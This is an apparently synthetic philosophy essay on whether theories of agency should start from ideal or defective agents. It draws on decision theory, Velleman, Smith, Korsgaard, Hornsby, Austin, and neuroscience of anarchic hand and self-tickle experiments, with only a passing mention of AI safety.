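# Ideal and defective agency as starting points in the philosophy of action and AI safety

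## What do "ideal" and "defective" agency mean?

The philosophy of action asks what it is to do something, as opposed to having something happen to you. Its central notion is agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent as a being with the capacity to act, and agency as the exercise of that capacity. Anyone who studies agents has to decide which kind to look at first. Many philosophers begin with an agent whose capacities all work, and treat compulsion, weakness of will and muddled choice as departures from it. Others begin with the limited and inconsistent agents found in real life. Researchers in AI safety, who study how to keep AI systems from doing harm, face the same choice, and much of their early theory assumed an ideally rational agent.

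Defining agency as "the capacity to act" does not explain much. Ferrero points out in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency* that quick definitions tend to be either empty or too wide. If agency is the power to make things happen, for example, the sun has it when it burns someone's skin. Looking at what agents do when something gets in their way helps more. Millgram (2019), in *Bounded Agency*, compares kicking a ball across a parking lot towards a car with walking to the car. A gust of wind or a group of children can stop the ball, but the walker leans into the wind, goes round the children and catches the eye of a distracted driver. An agent, then, is a system that acts, meaning that something like aims and a picture of the world guide what it does.

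An ideal agent is one whose capacities for agency all work fully. Millgram describes such an agent as "always and one-hundred-percent an agent", and adds that it need not be successful or morally attractive. A forger who knows exactly what she is doing and adapts to every setback could be an ideal agent, and so could an explorer who plans an expedition well but dies in a freak storm. Some philosophers think the capacity that matters most is full commitment to one's actions, while others think it is knowledge of what one is doing.

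In defective agency, a capacity is missing, impaired or idle. The classic case is weakness of will (akrasia), in which a person acts against her own judgement of what is best. Other cases include compulsion and inconsistent choice. Ferrero (2008), in *Action*, adds hypnosis and unconscious motives, where the behaviour starts within the person but seems to come from a part of her that she does not acknowledge as her own. Harry Frankfurt's example is an addict who reaches for the drug while wanting not to be moved by the desire for it. A person whose agency is defective still acts. Alfred Mele argues that someone who disowns her motive still takes part in what she does, though in a defective manner. This seems right, because the addict's reach for the drug is aimed and adjusted, unlike a spasm.

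Bounded agency is agency that works in some environments and fails in others because its resources and design are limited. Someone who makes plans and sticks to them does well in an orderly society and badly in a failed state, where no plan lasts. Nothing in the planner has broken; the surroundings have changed. (Millgram concludes that all real agency is bounded and that philosophers should give up describing an ideal.)

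### The standard story and expected utility

On the most widely accepted account of action, which David Velleman named the standard story, an action is a bodily movement that a belief and a desire cause in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* illustrates it with Larry, who goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes that he can get one there. The belief and desire both make sense of the trip and cause it. Donald Davidson, who gave the account its modern form in 1963, had an argument for the causal part. Larry may also want a cream soda and believe that Gus sells it. If he went for the haircut and not for the soda, the difference must be that the desire for a haircut caused him to go and the desire for soda did not. In later versions, the belief and desire cause an intention, which in turn causes the movement. The words "in the right way" exclude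 cases like Davidson's climber, who wants to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope and knows that he could do this by loosening his hold. The thought so unnerves him that his hands slip. His belief and desire caused the movement, but he did not let go intentionally. Philosophers still disagree about what the right way is.

Decision theory adds a rule about which action an ideally rational agent picks. The agent gives each possible outcome a utility, a number for how much she values it, and gives each way the world might be a probability. If an option *f* leads to outcome *x*₁ in circumstances *E*₁, to *x*₂ in circumstances *E*₂ and so on, its expected utility is

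EU(*f*) = *p*(*E*₁) × *u*(*x*₁) + *p*(*E*₂) × *u*(*x*₂) + …

and the rule is to choose the option with the highest total. Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, uses an example from the statistician Leonard Savage, in which a cook must decide whether to break a sixth egg into her omelette when the egg may be rotten. Suppose she values a six-egg omelette at 10, a five-egg omelette at 8 and a ruined one at 0, and thinks the chance of a rotten egg is 10%. Breaking the egg is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. Leaving it out is worth 8 for certain, so she should break it. If the chance of a rotten egg were 30%, breaking it would be worth only 7 and she should leave it out.

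An expected utility maximiser chooses in this way every time, using one fixed scale of utilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that if an agent's preferences between gambles obey certain axioms, a theorist can work out her utilities from those preferences alone. Savage later did the same for utilities and probabilities together. One of the axioms is transitivity, which requires that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The axioms constrain only how preferences fit together, so a cook who loved ruined omelettes and broke only the eggs she thought rotten would violate none of them.

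### Three jobs that an ideal can do

Buchak distinguishes several uses of this theory, and ideals of agency in general can be used in the same ways. People can use an ideal to judge whether someone is choosing as she ought, to explain what she is doing by comparing her with an agent who has no lapses, or to predict what she will do.

In Buchak's example, a person generally gets up at seven to run but occasionally oversleeps. An observer who uses the ideal as a reference case looks for the consistent set of preferences closest to the ones she shows, and concludes that she prefers to exercise in the morning. The observer then attributes the occasional lie-in to carelessness or weakness of will, rather than to a special desire for that one morning. The ideal can also serve as a standard, which she fails to meet on the days she oversleeps, or as a prediction that she will run every morning, which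 is false.

Someone can accept one of these uses and refuse the others. Psychologists and economists who found that people reliably violate expected utility theory have mostly stopped using it to predict behaviour. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky replaced it with prospect theory, in which people first simplify their options and then weigh gains and losses from a reference point. Their findings do not show that expected utility theory is wrong as a standard for how people should choose, just as mistakes in sums do not show that arithmetic is wrong. A shopkeeper may forecast sales by treating customers as maximisers without having a view about whether they ought to maximise or what goes on in their minds. A detective may explain a forger's slips by comparing the work with a flawless forgery, without admiring such a forgery or expecting to see one.

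The uses are linked, but each link needs its own argument. Buchak holds that explanation depends on the standard, because to act is to aim at taking the means to one's ends, even when one fails. Applying the standard can also depend on explanation, since a critic must work out what someone believes and wants before telling her where her choices went wrong, though not before merely calling them inconsistent. José Luis Bermúdez has defended a much tighter connection. He divides the jobs slightly differently, into guiding an agent's choices, assessing them, and explaining and predicting them. He argues that no version of decision theory can do all of these and that, because they are inseparable, no version can do any. In *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a review of his book, Buchak (2009) finds the first claim mostly convincing and doubts the second. People who assess a decision can use facts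 that the person deciding did not have, so their verdict cannot get all its force from its use in her deliberation. That objection seems sound, and it means one can accept the ideal as a standard and still ask for evidence that it explains or predicts anyone's choices.

### A bad aim or a failed capacity

When an agent does something regrettable, the fault may lie in the aim or in the agency. An embezzler who spends years planning a theft has a bad aim and pursues it competently. A bookkeeper who resolves not to steal, and then takes cash on an impulse she hates, has a decent aim, but her self-control fails. Training in self-control would help the bookkeeper, but it might well make the embezzler more dangerous.

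We usually can't observe an agent's aim, and then the same behaviour fits both descriptions. Suppose a woman resolves on Monday to finish a report by Friday, but she keeps answering messages all week, and on Friday the report is half done. She may be an ideal agent with a hidden preference for answering messages over finishing the report. In that case she did what she preferred at every moment, and the resolution was only something she told her manager or herself. Or she may be a defective agent who thought the report mattered more, even while she typed her replies, but whose self-control failed.

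A log of her week can't settle the question, because a theorist has a good deal of freedom in describing what she chose. Buchak illustrates this with an example from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, which frightens him. He would rather stay at home than visit Rome, which bores him. Yet he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying would be cowardly. These preferences are circular unless we treat staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering as a different outcome, for him, from staying at home when he could have gone to Rome. That is a fair reading of Maurice. But if there is no limit on such distinctions, a theorist can count "answering this message during a dull paragraph" as another thing the woman wanted, and every lapse becomes a success. The theory could then never be false of anyone. Buchak notes that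 it would also be impossible to distinguish a person who tries to maximise and makes a mistake from a person who is aiming at something else.

The two descriptions do have different implications for remedies. Suppose the woman could set a lock each evening to block her messages the next morning. If she prefers the messages, the lock only takes away something she wants, and she should leave it off. If she knows her self-control is failing, she should set the lock, perhaps even pay for it, and get more written. Paying her for each finished page would be a poorer test, since it would give her a reason to write under either description.

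Economists have run something close to this test. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment with around 2,000 American adults, whose phones recorded their time on social media and similar apps. One randomly chosen group could set daily limits, which took effect the next day and usually could not be overridden immediately. Setting a limit was optional and unpaid, yet 89% of the group used the feature, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, compared with people who did not have it. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. A separate offer of $2.50 for each hour people cut from their use had a larger effect, 56 minutes a day, but a paid reduction reveals less about whether people were failing by their own standards.

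People's demand for limits is hard to reconcile with the view that they were already doing just what they preferred. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song 2021), the earlier working paper on the experiment, defines a self-control problem as consuming more today than one would have chosen for oneself in advance. The limits let people act on that advance choice. A defender of the hidden preference can answer that each day's preferences were consistent but differed from those of the day before. This answer keeps an ideal agent for each day but gives up the idea of a single agent with one fixed scale of preferences.

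The test is imperfect. The working paper acknowledges that people sometimes accept such devices out of confusion or to please the experimenter, though this is less likely to explain why 78% of participants set limits that constrained them and kept them into the final weeks. The researchers also guided people through setting the limits, which probably increased the effect, and their volunteers were not representative of American adults. Refusing such a device is weaker evidence than accepting one, because someone who does not foresee her own lapses will see no need for it. People's wishes also varied widely. About 42% expressed no wish to change how much they used their phones, while about 40% wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth, so some people who spend the week on their messages may be doing what they want.

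So the woman with the report could be either kind of case, and how an observer understands her depends largely on which kind of agent he starts from. If he starts from the ideal agent, he will see her lapse as a departure from what a fully working agent with her aims would have done. He need not conclude that she secretly prefers her messages; Buchak starts from the ideal agent and still allows that the runner may be weak-willed. If he starts from defective agents, he will want to know how self-control ordinarily works and fails, and may be slow to consider that she never much wanted to write the report. Which kind of agent should an analysis use as the reference case for understanding all the others?

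## Why do many philosophers of action start from the ideal agent?

Philosophers of action usually model agency on someone who knows what she is doing and why. As Ferrero describes the typical case, she has deliberated, and she regards what she does as up to her and not as the work of alien forces. Much of what people do does not fit this description, such as when they dawdle, snap at their children or reach for another biscuit without thinking. Philosophers who start from this model therefore need an argument for doing so, and David Velleman, Michael Smith and Christine Korsgaard have each offered one.

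### What the standard story leaves out

Velleman's argument in "What Happens When Someone Acts?" (1992) begins with people who do not seem to be fully behind what they do. *Agency and Alienation*, Hornsby's critical discussion of the paper, recounts his examples: an addict who injects heroin although he knows it would be better to resist, someone who has little motivation because of depression or fatigue, and a person who explains afterwards that it was her resentment speaking, not her.

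In the standard story of action, an agent's belief and desire cause her movement. An addict injects heroin because he wants it and believes that the syringe will give it to him. Someone who takes a painkiller after thinking it over is also moved by a belief and a desire, so the standard story describes both people in the same way. If she takes part in her action more fully than the addict does, the difference must lie in something the story leaves out. A theorist will not find it by studying the addict, in whom it is missing or inactive. Velleman therefore thinks that a theory of action should begin with what he calls agency "par excellence", in which the agent plays her part in full.

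Velleman looks for a mental state that does the agent's job, which is to review the motives competing to move her and side with one of them. He does not think the agent is a further cause outside the events in her mind. Frankfurt had suggested that a person makes a motive her own by wanting it to move her. But the philosopher Gary Watson objected that she can feel as detached from that higher desire as from the original one. Watson suggested instead that a person's own motives are the ones that fit her values. Velleman replied that people can disown their values too. A man who gave up his parents' religion years ago may still find himself disapproving of card games on a Sunday, and wish that he did not. The same problem will affect any state that a person can step back from and assess.

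Velleman argues that the assessing is driven by a desire to act in accordance with reasons. Nobody can step back from this desire and ask whether to act on it, because asking that is already a search for reasons, which the same desire drives. The desire can also affect which of a person's other motives she acts on. Suppose the woman with the unfinished report wants to answer her messages more than she wants to write, but sees that she has better reason to write. Her desire to act in accordance with reasons adds its strength to her desire to write, so she writes, and Velleman counts this added strength as her own part in the action.

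Velleman's account needs a desire that people cannot lose while remaining agents and that can also determine which motive prevails, and it is doubtful that any desire meets both requirements. A desire to act for some reason or other is hard to lose while remaining an agent, but it cannot determine which motive prevails, because even the addict has a reason to take the drug, namely that it will bring relief. A desire to act for the best reasons could do so, but a person can lose interest in the best reasons and still be an agent. Velleman also needs to say what a reason is. In *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, Velleman (1996) himself makes this demand of philosophers who define rationality as an inclination to do whatever reasons favour. Without a test for what counts as a reason, he argues, this is like telling someone to hunt for "the quarry" without saying which animal it is. His own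 test is whether a consideration would make the action intelligible to the person doing it, so the desire becomes a desire to do what makes sense to her.

Hornsby objects that most action is neither Velleman's best case nor one of his defective ones. For example, a woman puts on her coat, leaves the office and buys an evening newspaper on her way to the bus. She expresses no deep values, hardly deliberates and needs no particular self-control, but her agency is not defective. Her ordinary beliefs and desires explain what she does. If this standard story is enough to account for her agency, a missing ingredient cannot explain why the addict's agency is defective.

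Velleman could answer that the desire to do what makes sense is on duty even here, and would stop her if she found herself boarding the wrong bus. That is plausible, but it has a price. If the ingredient is present on every uneventful trip home, then agency "par excellence" is just ordinary agency in working order, and there is nothing especially ideal about it. (Hornsby notes that Velleman had redrawn his line by 2000. He then contrasted autonomous action with mere activity, and put the defective cases in with mere activity.)

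Hornsby also rejects the premise that the standard story fits the addict. In her view, the story leaves the agent out of every action, because it describes states and events causing one another inside a person and never mentions the person doing anything. Adding another state to the chain would still leave the agent out. A reader who accepts that beliefs and desires are causes may find this too sweeping, but Hornsby seems right about the addict. The desire is his own even if he disapproves of it, and he takes part in what he does, as Mele also argued, but he lacks control.

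### Judging an agent by its kind

Michael Smith accepts the standard story and tries to derive an ideal from it. In *A constitutivist theory of reasons*, Smith (2013) borrows Judith Jarvis Thomson's idea of a goodness-fixing kind, a kind whose nature determines what counts as a good member of it. Anyone who knows that toasters are for warming and browning bread knows that a good toaster does not burn it. A good burglar reliably breaks in, steals things and escapes. Pebbles and clouds are not goodness-fixing kinds, since no pebble or cloud is better than another at being one.

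Smith thinks agents are like toasters in this respect. On the standard story, an agent is something that can act on its beliefs to get what it wants. Smith argues from this that a good agent is highly capable of knowing the world it lives in and of realising its final desires, its desires for things for their own sake, and that it uses both capacities. An ideal agent has and uses both to the maximum. If Smith is right, this is a reason to start from ideal agents, because anyone who understands what an agent is already understands, at least roughly, what an ideal one does.

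Nothing so far limits what an ideal agent may want. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that no final desire is contrary to reason, not even a preference for the destruction of the world over a scratched finger. Smith argues that this cannot be true of ideal agents. Suppose a mother wants, for its own sake, to believe that her son is innocent of a crime. If she fully uses her capacity to get what she wants, she will believe it whether or not it is true, so she cannot also fully use her capacity to know the world, which would make her belief depend on whether he is innocent. Hume's followers could reply that an ideal agent does well on one capacity at the expense of the other, but Smith thinks a mind without this conflict would be closer to the ideal. The conflict goes away if the mother wants not to interfere with her own efforts to know the world more than she wants to believe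 that her son is innocent.

Smith first extends this desire to the agent's own future. A mother who arranged things today so that she would believe in her son next year would be no more ideal than one who deceived herself now. An ideal agent therefore wants to keep her ability to think and not to interfere with her later use of it. She wants the same for her ability to get what she wants, which she could damage by laying traps for her future self. Smith then extends the desire to other people. An agent directly controls only her present beliefs and desires. She can only influence her later ones, but she can influence other people's too, and Smith sees no deep difference between these relationships. He concludes that an ideal agent wants not to interfere with anyone's use of the two capacities, and wants to do what she can to ensure that people have them. He calls these the desires to help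 and not interfere.

Smith then derives morality by adding the view that what someone has reason to want is what an ideal version of her would want. Everyone would then have reason to help and not interfere, whatever they cared about. Smith's example is a young man who promises to meet a friend at the cinema and stays away because he does not feel like going. He has wronged her by giving her a false belief and leading her to spend the evening on a plan that could not succeed. Smith's theory is a form of constitutivism, which derives norms for agents from what it is to be an agent or to act. If Smith is right, Millgram's skilful forger is not an ideal agent after all, since she makes her living by interfering with what her buyers know.

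Critics have concentrated on the step from what an agent is to what an ideal agent wants. Bukoski (2016), in *A Critique of Smith’s Constitutivism*, raised several objections, which Lindeman (2019) tries to answer in *Functional Constitutivism’s Misunderstood Resources*. Bukoski thinks that Smith has not justified the assumption that an ideal agent would preserve her own capacities into the future. A good missile, for example, destroys itself on reaching its target. Lindeman replies that a missile has a task it can complete, and it must hold together until then. Caring for one's family, staying healthy and, more generally, realising what one wants for its own sake have no finishing point, so an agent always needs her capacities.

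Bukoski also objects that Smith uses the word "ideal" in two senses. Smith argues that an agent who is ideal by the standards of agency would desire to help and not interfere, but his view about reasons concerns what a fully rational person would desire. Lindeman answers that a fully rational person's true beliefs about what is desirable must not depend on luck. Someone without the desires Smith describes might wreck her own thinking to get something else she wanted, so she would need luck to end up with true beliefs.

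The move from one's future self to other people is harder to defend. Bukoski asks why the obvious differences between them do not matter. Lindeman argues that an agent who hinders other people may damage her own future abilities, because she might one day need their help. To be certain of keeping her capacities, she would have to care about everyone's capacities, since she could conceivably depend on anyone.

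Lindeman herself is not convinced that Smith's project ultimately succeeds, and her defence requires a great deal of an ideal agent. A good toaster browns bread in an ordinary kitchen, but nobody who knows what toasters are thinks a good one must work in every possible kitchen. If "agent" is a kind like "toaster", then understanding the kind tells us what a good agent does, but not that a good agent must be guaranteed against every possible mishap.

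Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, makes that kind of guarantee central. In his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*, he had argued that people who reasoned perfectly about ethics would end up with the same desires. He now concedes that this argument failed, because two excellent philosophers could hear each other out and still disagree about utilitarianism, and he cannot call either a poor reasoner without first assuming who is right. So he starts from agency instead. He ranks agents from simple animals, perhaps including some insects, up to ideal agents, who would do what they have most reason to do in any situation they could face. If two accounts of the ideal agent are equally economical, he prefers the one on which she would do this more reliably. An agent with self-control is closer to the ideal than one without, because she can bring her desires back into line when they stray,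 for example by pinching herself.

By the same test, an agent who desires to help and not interfere is more reliable than one who lacks these desires, and she is more reliable still if everyone around her has them too. Smith therefore makes living among other ideal agents part of being an ideal agent. He adds that if one of them began to lapse, that agent's own self-control would correct it. This is hard to reconcile with the comparison to toasters, because some of the reliability that Smith credits to the ideal agent comes from her surroundings. A person whose neighbours turn violent may get less done without her own capacities becoming any worse.

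Even if the derivation works, helping and not interfering can conflict, as Davis (2016) points out in *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?* Suppose a man wants to take a drug that may damage his ability to think. Stopping him interferes with what he is doing now, but leaving him alone fails to protect capacities he will need later. Davis argues for at least a presumption in favour of not interfering, while Smith (2025), in *The Ethics of Agency*, holds that agents must weigh two such principles against each other. Davis acknowledges that an ideal agent would never create this problem, because she would want above all to keep her capacities intact. He tries to solve this by looking for conflicts that could arise between ideal agents and extending the result to everyone else. But anyone deciding what to do about the man with the drug would also want to know how well his judgement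 is working at the moment, which a description of ideal agents does not include.

David Enoch has a more general objection to constitutivism. Even if a being has to meet certain standards to count as an agent, someone can still ask why she should be an agent rather than a "shmagent", a being without the features that those standards come from. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* lists several replies and finds that none adequately explains what is wrong with the objection. But Enoch's objection applies only to the ideal as a standard for how to live. Philosophers can still use the ideal agent as a reference case for understanding defective ones, as a zoologist uses a healthy wolf to understand a sick one, without showing that anyone has a reason to be an agent.

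### Bad action as defective action

In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard compares actions to houses, an argument that Pauer-Studer (2017) explains in *Korsgaard’s Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*. The function of a house is to provide shelter, and its builders must put its parts together so that it does. A house that lets in the rain is a bad house, but it is still a house if it has walls and some kind of roof. Korsgaard thinks that actions have a function too. By acting, a person makes herself into a single agent, the author of what she does, rather than a collection of competing impulses.

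She derives morality from this. When you decide what to do, you choose which of your impulses to act on, so you must be something over and above them, and to be that you have to choose on a principle. The principle must also apply to other occasions, because if your reason for each choice had no bearing on any other, you would be no different from the series of impulses you followed. You must therefore act on principles that you can will as universal laws, which is what Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative requires. An action that violates it does a poor job of unifying the person, as a leaky roof does a poor job of keeping out the rain. She concludes that bad action is defective action, and that to understand it we must first understand action that unifies the person well.

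Korsgaard then has to explain how a bad action can be an action at all. If the categorical imperative makes agency possible, someone who breaks it should stop being an agent, and no one could be blamed for what she did. Korsgaard answers that unity comes in degrees, so someone who acts badly unifies herself poorly but still acts. Pauer-Studer finds this a strange account of evil. People who do terrible things often reflect carefully on their plans, and they may be as unified as anyone.

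Korsgaard takes another answer from Plato's *Republic*. A city can live under the wrong law, and so can a person who organises his life around something such as honour or a single obsession. This describes the embezzler well. But, as Pauer-Studer argues, it undermines Korsgaard's derivation of morality. If a person can unify himself under some other law, being unified does not require the categorical imperative.

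Pauer-Studer proposes treating the categorical imperative as a constitutive rule of morality, not of agency as such. A chess player who moves a pawn sideways once has made a mistake, but if she keeps doing it she is no longer playing chess. Similarly, someone can break a moral rule and remain a moral agent, while a person who rejects morality altogether may lose that standing and still be an agent. This seems right, and it restores the difference between a bad aim and a failed capacity, which Korsgaard's argument had removed. It also limits what her argument can support. A theorist may need to start from an agent who is unified enough to act, but that agent could still have bad aims, such as embezzling money.

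### Do defects presuppose an ideal?

Although Hornsby criticizes Velleman, she gives a better reason for starting from agents who function well. She argues that we understand people who are depressed, exhausted or weak-willed by knowing that they lack some capacity or fail to use it, and so we see them as beings who might have had it or used it. A stone also lacks self-control, but it is not weak-willed, because it could never have had any.

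Raising an arm is a simple case. On Hornsby's account, a person raises her arm intentionally when she tries to raise it and it goes up because she tries, in an exercise of her ability to raise it at will. Hornsby grants that this is circular, since it mentions the ability to raise an arm to explain what raising one is. The account is still useful, because we could not list the ways things can go wrong without knowing what it is for a person to raise her arm. Someone who holds the arm down thwarts the ability, and paralysis destroys it. In anarchic hand syndrome, a rare result of brain injury, a hand moves against its owner's will and without any use of the ability. If a neuroscientist steps in after she has tried and makes the arm go up himself, he pre-empts the ability.

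Smith relies on the same order of explanation in his account of blame. A person who did not look at the evidence is at fault if they could have looked, but has an excuse if they were unable to. To tell which is true, we need to know what the ability is and whether the person had it.

The argument seems sound, but it concerns individual capacities, and a person can have a capacity without having it perfectly. To tell a patient that he is short-sighted, an optician needs only the idea of an eye that can read a chart from across the room, not one that could read it from a mile away. Likewise, to call someone weak-willed, we need only the idea of a person who can generally do what she thinks best with reasonable effort.

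A defender of the ideal might reply that "normal" needs a standard other than the average, because in a town where nearly everyone gambled compulsively, the gamblers would still have poor self-control. This is right, so the reference case must be an agent in working order, whether or not such agents are common. But working order can mean having enough self-control for the things people need to do, such as keeping appointments and paying the rent. We can tell that someone has too little self-control without knowing what perfect self-control would be, just as a teacher can tell that a pupil reads badly without any conception of a perfect reader.

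The defender argues more plausibly that we cannot describe an ability without describing success. An ability to know things is an ability to get them right, so anyone who understands it understands mistakes as failures. But we can understand success without understanding an ideal agent. The woman who bought her newspaper succeeded completely in buying it, but Smith's ideal agent would also succeed in doing what she had most reason to do in every other situation she could possibly have met.

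An agent can also have each capacity without having all of them at full strength. Hornsby describes an "agent-in-the-highest-degree", who reflects on herself fully, has complete self-control, acts on her values, reasons well, is alert to her circumstances and puts her heart into what she does. Hornsby says it would be remarkable if anyone could show all of this at once. Some of these qualities can conflict, since a passenger absorbed in examining her motives may well miss her stop. Smith's two capacities, knowing things and getting what one wants, can conflict too, as they do for the mother who wants to believe in her son. We understand each of these capacities, but we need Smith's long and disputed argument to say what a being with both at their maximum would be like. Someone can therefore agree that capacities come before their defects and still decline to begin with the ideal agent, as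 Millgram does.

Hornsby does find a use for the highest degree of agency. People would like to be ready for whatever life brings, and they can learn what to hope for from a description of someone perfectly equipped for it. Such a person would not need much self-control on a quiet bus ride, but she would have it if something happened that called for it. This makes the ideal a standard or an aspiration, though it does not follow that we need it to explain people who fall short.

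For example, to say that self-control failed in the woman who answered messages all week, an observer has to believe that she was able to close her inbox and write. He can look for evidence in what she does at other times, such as whether she stops typing when she has a train to catch. He has to know which abilities people use when they stick to a plan, but he does not have to ask what she would have done with unlimited willpower. Hornsby's argument does not explain how to identify those abilities. The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin thought that a good way was to look at how actions go wrong.

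## What do breakdowns of agency reveal?

When an action goes smoothly, it is hard to see what went into it. A woman who makes a pot of tea notices how full the kettle is, chooses tea over coffee and guides her hand to the handle, but if someone asks what she did, she will say that she made tea. Austin (1956) argued in *A Plea for Excuses* that "the abnormal will throw light on the normal", and that philosophers could learn about these hidden steps from what people say when things go wrong.

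Austin first separated excuses from justifications. A man who drops a tea tray may say that he did it to stop a quarrel from breaking out. That is a justification, because he claims that dropping the tray was right. If he says that there was a wasp, he is making an excuse, because he admits that dropping the tray was bad but denies that he was fully responsible.

Different excuses apply to different kinds of failure. Suppose you and a neighbour each keep a donkey in the same field, and you decide to shoot yours. If you choose the wrong target and shoot your neighbour's donkey thinking it is your own, you have shot it by mistake. If you aim at your own donkey but the animals move as you fire, so that you miss and hit your neighbour's, you have shot it by accident.

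Austin used such differences to divide acting into stages. People take in information, appreciate the situation, apply principles to it, make a plan, decide, and control their movements as they carry the plan out. Clumsiness and inattention are failures in carrying out the plan. Austin thought that people too often overlooked the stage of appreciating the situation. A general can have accurate reports and sound principles of war and still choose a disastrous plan, because he never put what he knew into a form he could apply the principles to. A dinner guest fails in a similar way if he knows that his host has just lost her job and tells a funny story about redundancies. He has no false belief and doesn't want to hurt her. The standard story, which mentions only beliefs and desires, doesn't obviously account for his failure. Neither does expected utility theory, which starts from a given list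 of options and outcomes.

It also matters which action an excuse is for. Austin discusses an 1874 trial in which an asylum attendant named Finney had scalded a patient to death in the bath. Finney said that he had asked the patient to get out, that a new attendant had distracted him with a question, and that he had then turned on the hot tap by mistake. The judge told the jury to choose between gross carelessness and inadvertence, which he equated with an accident, and they acquitted Finney. Austin complains that the judge never made clear which action he was describing. Finney turned the tap by mistake, but he did not scald the patient by mistake. If he was careless, it may have been in handling the tap or in assuming that the patient had got out. Knowing that a belief and a desire caused his hand to move would not help us choose between these descriptions.

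Austin made a related point about weakness of will, that people often give in to temptation "with calm and even with finesse". In his example, an ice-cream dessert at a college dinner is cut into one portion for each person, and he is tempted to take two. If he does, he gives in to temptation and perhaps acts against his principles, but he does not snatch the portions from the dish and wolf them down. So the woman who answered messages all week may have been weak-willed even if nobody saw her struggle.

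Austin acknowledged that excuses are limited evidence. People have coined words for the failures that matter in daily life, and may have none for the rest. For example, an animal that meets an obstacle it cannot get past often starts some wild, unrelated activity. Humans do this too, but English has no ordinary adverb for it. The distinctions in our language also may not all fit together into a single model of action. Austin therefore called ordinary language the first word but not the last, and recommended psychology as a further source.

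### Movements without intentions

Neurologists have since described patients whose actions go wrong in ways that excuses do not cover. Hornsby's example is anarchic hand syndrome, in which the patient's hand makes skilful movements that the patient does not want and cannot stop. One patient found that her right hand had picked up a pencil and begun to scribble, and she complained that it would not do what she wanted. Such patients agree that the hand is theirs but deny that its actions are. According to *Sense of agency in health and disease*, their other movements still feel voluntary.

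Pacherie's *The anarchic hand syndrome and utilization behavior* (2007) compares patients with anarchic hand syndrome to patients with utilisation behaviour, which can follow damage to the frontal lobes. People with utilisation behaviour use whatever objects are in front of them, even when this is inappropriate. When the neurologist François Lhermitte placed three pairs of glasses in front of a patient, one after another, the patient put on each pair and ended up wearing all three. Another patient, on hearing that the examiner's flat was a museum, began commenting on the pictures, then found a hammer and hung one. In both conditions, an object triggers a movement that the patient fails to hold back. But the patients with utilisation behaviour were never surprised by what they did. When Lhermitte asked for their reasons, they said things like "I thought you wanted me to use them".

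Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith (2002), in *Abnormalities in the awareness of action*, explain this difference with the comparator model. Suppose you reach for a cup. One system in your brain works out the muscle commands that should bring your hand to it. Another receives a copy of those commands and predicts where your hand will go and what you will feel. Before any feedback arrives, your brain compares the predicted result with the one you want, so that it can correct the movement early. After your hand has moved, your brain compares the predicted sensations with the actual ones and tones down those that match, which helps you tell your own touch from someone else's.

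Much of this happens without awareness, as Frith, Blakemore and Wolpert (2000) also noted in *Abnormalities in the awareness and control of action*. In one experiment, when a target jumped unexpectedly, people began correcting their hand movements more than 200 milliseconds before they noticed the jump. People do seem to be aware of the prediction, since they report starting a movement about 80 milliseconds before it begins, too early to be feeling the movement itself.

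On this model, a person with an anarchic hand still has an intention and knows where the hand is, so she notices the mismatch. Her intention fails to suppress responses to nearby objects, as it normally would. This suppression also fails in utilisation behaviour, but Blakemore and colleagues suggest that there the patient forms no intention for the movement to conflict with.

The model also covers people with schizophrenia who have passivity experiences. They feel that an outside force is controlling their movements, although they usually make the movements they intended. In *Touching on the cause of delusions*, Blakemore (2003) quotes a patient who said, "My fingers pick up the pen, but I don't control them." If the prediction is faulty, the brain will not tone down the sensations caused by the person's own movement, so the movement may seem to come from elsewhere.

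### The self-touch experiment

This explanation implies that people with passivity experiences should feel their own touch as strongly as someone else's. In healthy people the two feel different. In *Central cancellation of self-produced tickle sensation*, Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith (1998) used a device to stroke people's left palms, moved either by the person's own right hand or by the experimenter. People found the touch less ticklish when they moved the device themselves. In a later experiment, the researchers added a delay of 100, 200 or 300 milliseconds between the right hand's movement and the touch on the left palm. The longer the delay, the more ticklish the touch became, although nobody noticed the delays. This is good evidence that the effect depends on a precisely timed prediction and not just on knowing that one is touching oneself.

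Blakemore, Smith and colleagues (2000), in *The perception of self-produced sensory stimuli in patients with auditory hallucinations*, then tested people with schizophrenia, people with bipolar disorder or depression, and healthy volunteers. They divided the patients into those with auditory hallucinations, passivity experiences or both, and those with neither. Each person rated touches on their left palm, produced either by a movement of their own right hand or by the experimenter. Healthy volunteers and patients without the symptoms rated their own touch as less intense, less tickly and less pleasant than an identical touch from the experimenter, but patients with the symptoms did not. The difference seemed to depend on the symptoms rather than on a diagnosis of schizophrenia.

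The result fits the model well, but it does not isolate passivity, because the researchers grouped people who had passivity experiences with people who heard voices. The groups they compared may also have differed in other ways that affected their ratings. In *Evidence for sensory prediction deficits in schizophrenia*, Shergill, Samson and colleagues later found that patients with schizophrenia dampened self-produced sensations significantly less than healthy people did. This supports the general idea of a faulty prediction, though a comparison between patients and healthy people cannot tie the fault to a particular symptom. A faulty prediction could also make a movement feel strange, but that alone would not lead most people to conclude that someone else was moving their arm. Blakemore and colleagues therefore suppose that something has also gone wrong with how these patients form beliefs.

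### From dissociations to components

All these explanations rely on dissociations, cases in which one ability fails while another survives. If one car has working headlights but no horn, and another has a horn but no headlights, then neither device can depend entirely on the other. The first car alone would show only that the headlights don't depend entirely on the horn. A patient may lose only one ability simply because it is the most demanding, so researchers look for another patient with the opposite pattern.

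Optic ataxia is nearly the opposite of anarchic hand. People with optic ataxia can see an object fairly clearly and intend to pick it up, but they reach for it clumsily because their brains do not adjust the movement to its shape and position. An anarchic hand makes movements that fit the object but that the person does not intend. We can reasonably infer that intending to pick something up and fitting one's grip to it involve partly separate processes.

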